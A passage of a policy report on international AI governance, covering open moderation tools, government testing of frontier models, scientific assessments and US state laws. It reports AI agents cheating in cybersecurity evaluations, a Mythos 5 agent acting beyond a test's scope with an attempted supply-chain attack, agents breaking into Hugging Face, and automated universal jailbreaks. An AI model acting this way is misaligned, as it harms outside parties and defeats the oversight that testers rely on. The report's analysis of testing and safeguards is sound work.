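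Free software still needs people to install and maintain it. In May, ROOST acknowledged that Coop was complicated to install, partly because of choices its commercial developers had made. ROOST has since simplified the process. Fifteen months after the launch, it had received many contributions from outside programmers but had not yet hired a full-time engineer for its development team. Adapting donated programs is a reasonable start for a young organisation, but platforms that rely on Coop to meet a legal duty need to know that someone will repair it promptly when it fails.

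It is also hard to say how many children or other users the tools have protected. The number of events processed measures the tools' workload rather than their effect, and a platform may detect more abuse because its software has improved or because there is more abuse. François conceded at the end of 2025 that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, did not exist yet. In November 2026 ROOST began a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff of its technical committee, of how accurately the available tools detect child abuse images. Platforms need this information to choose a tool and decide how much human checking it requires.

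### The partnership with Mila

Moderation software of this kind deals mostly with what people send to one another. Young people now confide in chatbots too, and the replies can be harmful. In late May 2026, at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, ROOST agreed to work on this problem with Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. According to Mila (2026), the partners will begin with tools that detect when a chatbot encourages self-harm or suicide and direct the user towards help. They then intend to address violent extremism and the sexual exploitation of children.

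Their first product is a small filter that checks a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. It can run on an ordinary computer, and a developer can add it to a more general filter. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives the results of two early tests:

- On 1,200 artificial examples that the developers had kept out of the training data, the filter scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.
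- On a smaller set of indirect or coded replies, written by hand, it caught about 89 per cent of the harmful ones.

The second result is probably the better guide, since real conversations are often indirect. Even that test did not use real chatbot replies, which the filter's developers want to try next. The filter also examines only one reply at a time, so it can miss the danger in a reply like "Yes, that would work", which looks harmless without the question. Mila and ROOST plan versions that consider the whole conversation and work in several languages. They released the current version as a trial, which is reasonable as long as developers who use it treat it as an extra precaution and not as a replacement for human help.

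### Current AI

Current AI has a wider purpose and much more money than ROOST. It launched in Paris on 11 February 2025 to support AI projects in the public interest. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) describes a $400 million investment from the French government, the AI Collaborative and other governments, foundations and companies, including Google and Salesforce. The money is meant to widen access to good data and pay for open-source tools, among other things. Current AI seems to be the "platform and incubator" for public-interest projects that governments described in the Paris statement.

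According to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), the foundation's founders hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Only $400 million had backers at the launch, so the larger sum should not be counted as a result of the summit.

The $400 million is the amount funders promised Current AI, and it doesn't measure what has been built. Current AI makes grants, so its results will be the data and software that other groups produce with its money. To judge it, outsiders would need a list of the grants, the amounts paid and the resulting products. It would also help to know which projects would have gone ahead anyway, because a government or foundation can relabel money it already meant to spend.

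Little of this money has to be spent on safety. Better data in a neglected language, for example, could make a medical chatbot more useful, but whether it was also safer would depend on how its developers tested it. Even so, Current AI may be worth funding for its other benefits.

### The New Delhi charter and commons

The New Delhi summit produced looser shared resources. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI sets out voluntary principles on access to AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform where countries can share practical uses of AI that others might copy. The Trusted AI Commons, the collection of tools and tests mentioned in the summit declaration, is the most relevant to safety.

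The governments pledged no money for any of the three in that declaration. The charter itself is only a text. It may help officials argue for fairer access, but it gives no computing power to universities that lack it. For that, governments would have to follow it with money, chips or computing time, which could then be counted.

The two commons need editors as much as contributors. Tools go out of date, and some rely on faulty methods, as many in the OECD's catalogue did. An official in a small ministry might reasonably assume that a tool in an international collection is reliable, so the Trusted AI Commons could do harm unless somebody tests the entries, removes the bad ones and answers questions about the rest.

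ROOST began with far less government backing than the Trusted AI Commons, but it has the advantage of maintaining a few programs under its own name, so users know who is responsible when one fails. The Commons could cover many more subjects, including tests of AI models themselves, if its supporters pay for the same kind of upkeep.

### Do the funders shape the tools?

Companies with much to gain from a good reputation for safety, most clearly Roblox, helped found ROOST. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group*, published at the launch, mentions that Bloomberg Businessweek had reported on Roblox's "pedophile problem" the year before. When legislators or parents ask about its conduct, a company in that position can point to the tools it has given away.

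The funders also overlap, with Google, the AI Collaborative and the McGovern Foundation supporting both ROOST and Current AI. Martin Tisné, whom François thanked for the AI Collaborative's support, was also one of the French government's envoys for the summit that presented the two organisations. None of this is improper, but much the same people helped to choose the summit's projects, pay for them and announce their success.

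François replies that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization". Most of its directors come from outside the companies that fund it, and foundations provide part of the money. The software itself offers better protection, because anyone can read the code and it would be hard to hide a feature that favoured Google or Discord. A platform that disliked ROOST's decisions could also keep its copy and develop it differently, so nobody could switch Coop off as Twitter switched off Smyte.

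This is a good answer to the fear of hidden bias in the code. It is less convincing about priorities, since nobody can inspect or adapt a tool that ROOST has decided not to build. ROOST makes software for organisations that host content and has ruled out tools for those organisations' users. It gives the practical reason that it wants to concentrate on internal tools, but the choice also suits its corporate funders, who would probably be less enthusiastic about a free program that helped users document a platform's failures.

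The classifiers are another weak point because Google or OpenAI could withdraw access, change the terms or start charging. Coop's users would then lose part of their detection, much as Smyte's customers did. ROOST reduces this risk by supporting models from competing companies and distributing some that platforms can run on their own machines.

Portnoff's study could be a useful test of ROOST's independence. If it compares Google's and OpenAI's classifiers with others, ROOST may have to publish results that embarrass two of its founders.

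### Moderation software and severe risks

Coop and Osprey address different problems from the severe risks that worried governments most at Bletchley. ROOST's plans for the second half of 2026 cover subjects such as child abuse, hate speech and mental health, but do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

ROOST's supporters can fairly answer that it never promised to solve these problems. The Bletchley Declaration also covered existing harms, and a tool that helps one small company find an abused child is justified even if it has nothing to do with superintelligence.

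They can also argue that some of the same methods work against more serious misuse. A developer could give gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that prohibits instructions for making weapons and place it between a chatbot and its users. Osprey might help identify a group of accounts that split a dangerous request into innocent-looking parts. A queue and a record of decisions would let trained staff review suspicious cases and decide whether to close an account or call the police.

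Moderation software works only if the company running the model wants the safeguards and can see what its users are doing, so it does not protect against someone misusing an open-weight model on a private computer. It also cannot show in advance whether a new model can design a pathogen or deceive its developers. Testing for those abilities is the job of the companies and the government institutes that examine models.

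ROOST's progress is poor evidence that the summits have made frontier AI safer, and the organisers of the Paris summit could not offer it in place of the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. A shared program for testing dangerous capabilities would be more relevant to frontier safety, but harder to develop in public, because detailed tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that an attacker could use.

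## Shared testing and scientific assessment

AI safety institutes do most of governments' technical work on severe risks. They test whether models can break into computer systems, help make biological weapons or escape human control. Leaders and companies agreed on the outline of this work at Bletchley, where governments also backed a scientific report on AI safety.

### The Bletchley statement on testing

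The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), issued as a chair's statement, lists the leaders and companies that met on 2 November 2023. The leaders represented Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but was not in this smaller group.

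The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that tests should be run before and after release. Governments planned to invest in their own testing and to work towards shared methods. They would also share results with other countries where people would use a model, if they could do so safely. Britain's first task for its new institute was to have a testing process ready for the models due in 2024.

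No company promised in this statement to hand over a particular model or to do so by a set time before release. The participants did not settle how long testers would have, whether they could examine a model without its safeguards, or whether a company would wait for the results. They also left open what would happen if a model did badly in testing or a company refused access.

In a sentence that became more important later, governments recognised their increasing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries". The statement added that this did not affect other governments' duty to protect their own citizens. Every company at the meeting except Mistral was American or American-owned, so Britain was setting up an institute to test models over which the US government had the stronger claim.

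### How a government tests a model

A government needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so testing normally begins with an access agreement. In May 2026 the American institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

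The testers then choose the tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its foreign counterparts completed joint guidance on this step, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance recommends that testers first decide what they want to find out, then select tests to match. They should keep the conditions comparable, and keep adjusting the set-up until it brings out what the model can really do, because a poor set-up could make a dangerous model look harmless.

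They should also keep proper logs, because a high score may mean only that a model cheated. AISI reported the same month that it had found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

Testers can arrange to have a model's safeguards switched off to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. They can also test with the safeguards on to find out how hard they are to get past. A reader who confuses the two results may badly misjudge a model.

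AISI then uses its findings in regular contact with the developer, British national security officials and foreign partners, according to a UK government factsheet. A developer that hears of a weakness before release has time to correct it. Publication comes last and is often incomplete. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions also risks making the test unreliable, because developers may train later models on them.

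#### An example: Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, so other governments and companies could learn about the model's abilities a few days before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

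The first was ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used to assess Astra. It contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, a model tries to reach a series of milestones, from crashing the program to running code of the model's choice, which would let an attacker take control.

For the second, the institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

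| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Flaws with full control | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 attempts | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

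UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was well behind the best models but could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They tested it on a simulated network that was easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is weak evidence about how often it would succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it. The token limit matters too, since AISI has found that models can do more when given more computing power.

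The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares abilities and gives little indication of which model would have been more useful to a criminal in July. K3 may have been more useful than the American models, even though it was weaker.

AISI also compared open and closed models more generally that month and found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This shrinking gap is a rough estimate of how much time defenders gain when a company restricts a closed model.

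Neither institute said what score would make a model too dangerous to release. Governments had planned at Seoul to work on this question. Without such a threshold, test results can inform a decision, but no result automatically leads to one.

#### When the test itself causes harm

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cybersecurity evaluation acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI examined 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which included an attempted supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install).

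AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security arrangements and acknowledged in October that it still had work to do. Its openness compares well with that of many companies. But an institute that asks developers for their most dangerous models needs to show it can contain them, and the incident will have made some developers and governments more cautious.

### Access, and what happens when a company refuses

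AISI has often received models before their release, and had begun pre-release testing by February 2024. Later that year, it and the American institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

All of this depended on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Henry de Zoete, who had led the preparations for Bletchley and by then ran AISI, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. De Zoete stressed that AISI still had early access to other leading models, and that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test those that represented jumps in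 capability.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Presumably AISI could still use the public versions but could not study the models before release or without safeguards.

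A senior American official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The first point follows from the Bletchley statement, in which governments recognised a special role for the country where a model is developed. The claim about policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American officials had already examined that model.

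The White House had good reasons to want access first. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, officials may want to repair American systems before more people can use it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already provided for early access. Developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the delay were short and predictable, and companies planned releases around it, AISI would have time for its own tests. With an open-ended delay, AISI might receive a model only after the public does.

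The White House restored the UK's access in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. LBC calls the original measure a ban, but the earlier reports describe a request. It is unclear whether the companies would have been penalised for ignoring it.

Britain had few options besides lobbying. AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether the government would make testing before release compulsory, the minister Feryal Clark promised AI legislation and pointed to AISI's work (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). If a company refuses access, a government can tell the public, test the model after its release, or make access a condition of something the company wants, such as a public contract,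 but none of these would give it the model before release if the company still refused.

The US government has more influence over American developers, but its scheme is voluntary too. Trump's order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The White House completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which models the government expects to see or what it will do with the test results.

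#### A weaker American institute

The American claim to test first would be easier to defend if the US institute were stronger. Renamed again, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press story in El Comercio, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI receives. The center dismissed one director in April 2026 within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been standing in since.

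CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear officials will tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

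Both could happen, but secrecy is a problem even if nobody interferes with the findings. If CAISSI examines a model for 30 days and publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether the model passed or worried the testers. The center still works on testing methods. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, developed under a partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models answered most questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

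### The network of institutes

At Seoul, leaders called for AI safety institutes to work together. The institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. All except Kenya had taken part in the Bletchley statement on testing, as had Germany and Italy, which are not members of the network. China is not a member either, so no member has authority over the developers of Chinese models, although the network can test those models once they are available.

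The closest cooperation has been between Britain and the United States. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access and exchange staff, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3. In a joint exercise that AISI described in July 2025, the institutes worked on better ways to test whether agents leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or create cybersecurity threats. Such exercises are valuable even if they produce no verdict on a model, because institutes that set up a test differently may disagree about the same system.

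In an article for the network, Singapore's institute advises evaluators of AI agents to test the whole system in a realistic setting and to examine how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. For example, an agent could book the right flight but send the customer's passport details to a stranger in the process.

#### Dropping the word "safety"

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also announced that Britain would coordinate the network. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted that the new name omits "safety".

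The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names that year. The network's new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, though neither government has given this as the reason. In February 2026 CAISI (2026) said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. This purpose is narrower than reducing the risks of AI, but it gave the United States a reason to stay.

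The new name changes the institutes' daily work less than it suggests, because they were already testing models and improving their methods. Their first joint guidance, completed when they met in Seoul in July 2026, should make results from different countries easier to compare. It is mainly for independent evaluators, and its four parts cover aims and benchmarks, comparability, drawing out a model's abilities, and running the tests. None covers which results should stop a model's release. A network with "safety" in its name might not have answered that question either, but a network for measurement can more easily treat it as outside its remit.

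Countries also cooperate outside the network. Britain signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany in June.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is meant to give officials a broader view of AI than they can get from testing one model. It brings together published research on the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Governments at Bletchley asked for it, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

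More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one member of a panel that advises Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the experts "had full discretion over the report's content". A government can therefore comment on a draft through its nominee but cannot remove a finding it dislikes. This protects the science from politics, but because governments don't approve the conclusions, they can also ignore them without contradicting anything they have endorsed.

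Under the rules, authors should seek consensus but also explain where experts disagree and why. If differences remain, the report can record dissenting views (UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024)). This matters because respected researchers disagree about whether the worst risks are realistic. A report limited to points everyone accepted might leave out the questions that most concern governments.

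Britain has more influence than the other countries because it commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Some contributors are also among the people the report discusses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, one of the organisations that Google gave access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Lucia Velasco, the first author of the proposal for standing summit rules. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it is still a reason to want a wide advisory panel.

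#### What it concludes about safeguards

The 2026 edition favours several layers of protection, since any one of them may fail. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) highlights three of the practices the edition discusses: working out how people might misuse a model, testing for dangerous abilities, and reporting incidents. Companies' frameworks already cover the first two, at least on paper. Incident reports add evidence about what went wrong in practice, including failures nobody had thought to test for.

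Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests, a filter catches 90 per cent of the rest, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of the remainder. Only one request in a thousand gets through if the layers fail independently, but up to one in a hundred could if the same trick defeats both the model and the filter. This is a realistic worry because AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated way of producing "universal jailbreaks", prompts that overcome safeguards across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

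#### How governments have used it

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes. Australia's industry department presents the report on its website and names Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national research agency, as the Australian on the advisory panel. This brings the report to officials' attention, but it isn't evidence that the report changed their decisions.

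The New Delhi summit was a better test of the report's influence. Governments met there in the same month that the 2026 edition came out, but their declaration did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". They had commissioned a scientific assessment of the risks but hardly drew on it in their main political text. The report may have had more influence on ministries and regulators, who need a reliable summary when they draft rules, but that influence is much harder to trace.

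### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI and its own meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in resolution 79/325. Governments had supported the idea in their Paris statement. According to Fudan University, the panel is to provide a common factual basis, while the Dialogue gives all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society, a place to discuss policy.

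The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity (United Nations). Its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published a preliminary report covering seven subjects shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities.

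| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley; commissioned by the UK | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly |
| Participants | More than 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries and three international bodies | 40 experts | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Seven areas of AI, including its science | AI governance, including its opportunities |
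| Output | Full reports in 2025 and 2026, after an interim one in 2024 | Preliminary report in 2026, then yearly reports | Discussions in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew attention to the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over AI, and AI's ability to spread convincing falsehoods (ITU). At the launch of the panel's report, he told governments not to wait for a final version before acting (United Nations (2026)).

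#### Is a second assessment necessary?

The two scientific bodies share a chair and draw on much of the same research. Experts who write for both have less time for other work, and governments could quote whichever report suits them.

The UN panel nevertheless has a mandate from an assembly to which every country belongs, an advantage that better science alone could not give the Safety Report. A government that was not invited to Bletchley therefore has less reason to dismiss the panel's findings as the work of a British-led group. Mila quotes the co-chairs describing the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, not only the few whose countries develop AI. The panel would also preserve some of the work if a future British government stopped paying for the Safety Report.

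The Safety Report can be more detailed because it has a narrower subject and many more authors. The panel would add most if it relied on the Safety Report for extreme risks and concentrated on questions that have received less attention, such as how AI affects poorer countries. Bengio leads both, so they should be able to divide the work this way.

#### Competition with the summits

The Global Dialogue has a standing secretariat, which the summits have never had. Guterres's office, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office run it, according to the United Nations (2026). These offices can remind governments of unfinished work, and every member state has the right to attend the Dialogue.

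The summits still have a role. Companies made their safety promises at a summit, and leaders of the main AI powers may be more willing to bargain in a small group than in front of 193 states. The United States may be especially reluctant to let the UN take the lead, since Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". Britain also wants the G20 to take up the subject, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that common principles and standards for frontier AI will be the main focus of the British presidency.

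The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, weeks before the Geneva summit. The panel's next report will be ready for that meeting, so Switzerland could use its findings to prepare the summit declaration. Delegations with small staffs will have to prepare for both meetings at once and may find it hard to tell which should address problems such as the missing risk thresholds.

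## From voluntary statements to binding rules

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, but a company that broke the promise risked little more than embarrassment. By July 2026 the EU and three American states had written a similar duty into law. The state laws are stricter than the Seoul commitments about what companies must disclose and when, but they don't require a company to stop work on a dangerous model unless it has promised to do so in its own framework.

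### The duty to publish a framework

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of very large-scale harm. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance another way.

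California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. The Seoul commitments covered all these subjects.

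New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with wording very close to that of California's law. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also follows California's law closely, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it adds a yearly independent audit.

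The laws identify powerful models partly by the number of calculations, or "operations", that developers use to train them.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
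| What they must publish | A framework, supplied to the AI Office | A framework with thresholds; a summary of risk assessments with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Who checks | The AI Office | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | An independent auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue |
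| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | As in New York |
| Date of effect | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's threshold for computing power is a tenth of the American one, and the EU sets no minimum revenue, so its rules can cover companies that the state laws don't. Mistral AI, for instance, published no framework after Seoul, but it has signed the EU code and must submit a framework to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk. The public might still not see that framework, since the code requires signatories to give it to the regulator.

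In all three states, developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents, but they don't need a framework.

### What legislators added and what they left out

The state laws close several gaps in the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a new model, which allowed Google to delay its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its risk summary by the day it releases a model, so a similar delay would now break the law. The developer must also state how far outside evaluators were involved.

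A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the type of omission and keep the full text for five years.

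Every three months, a large developer must normally also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This requirement is useful because a capable model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

But the state laws omit the most demanding Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot reduce enough. A developer must describe how it takes its assessments into account when deciding on a release, but it may set its thresholds wherever it likes and describe a weak process, as long as it follows that process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, acknowledges that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose.

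A promise to stop is enforceable in these states only if a company puts one in its own framework, which gives companies a legal reason to change "will" to "may". Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Competition is the likelier explanation, and there is no evidence that the law prompted the change, but the law did make a firm promise riskier to leave in the framework.

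The EU code comes closer to the Seoul wording. Its signatories commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The company still makes that judgement, but a regulator with the power to impose fines can question it.

California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Penalties could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones could be equally dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and legislators based SB 53 largely on its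 recommendations.

#### A narrow definition of an incident

The rules on reporting incidents set strict deadlines but cover few incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. All three states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

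Under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion, it would have had to report the incident only if a model had deceived OpenAI itself to get round the company's controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents, but its author limited some types to those that cause actual harm. Many dangerous failures cause no harm the first time, and a regulator that hears about them could warn other developers.

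### The long delay over independent audits

In October 2023, scientists meeting at Ditchley Park had asked governments to require independent audits, and the civil society groups at Bletchley asked for compulsory independent testing a few days later. SB 1047 would have required audits in California. After the veto, legislators included audits in SB 53, starting in 2030, then removed them to satisfy opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made similar concessions. It cut its maximum penalties by nine tenths, which left $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

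Without audits, California relies on people inside the companies, journalists and the Attorney General to notice a broken promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for this and quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. If employees who work on the risk of critical incidents report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, the developer may not punish them. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must update them every month. Legislators dropped contractors from this protection, although companies often hire outsiders to test their models.

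Illinois returned to the earlier idea of audits. The engrossed bill, a version that preceded the signed Act, sets out how they would work (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, though the developer can require this to happen on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

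The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Nobody has to retest the model or decide whether its thresholds are low enough, so a company with a vague framework could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which overstates what they cover. The Ditchley scientists had wanted auditors to evaluate the safety of the models themselves.

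An audit of compliance is still useful because an auditor with internal records can find out whether a company ran the tests it described. Researchers who scored the companies' promises could work only from published documents.

### How much the laws owe to the summits

The main evidence linking the summit commitments to EU rules comes from Velasco and colleagues, who wrote that the code of practice "built upon" them. Several of them knew the process well, but they were also arguing that the summits had succeeded and should continue. The AI Act was under way before Bletchley, and it would have needed some means of showing compliance even if companies had promised nothing at Seoul. The Seoul summit more plausibly influenced the form of the duty, because many companies had already agreed to write frameworks with thresholds by the time experts were drafting the code.

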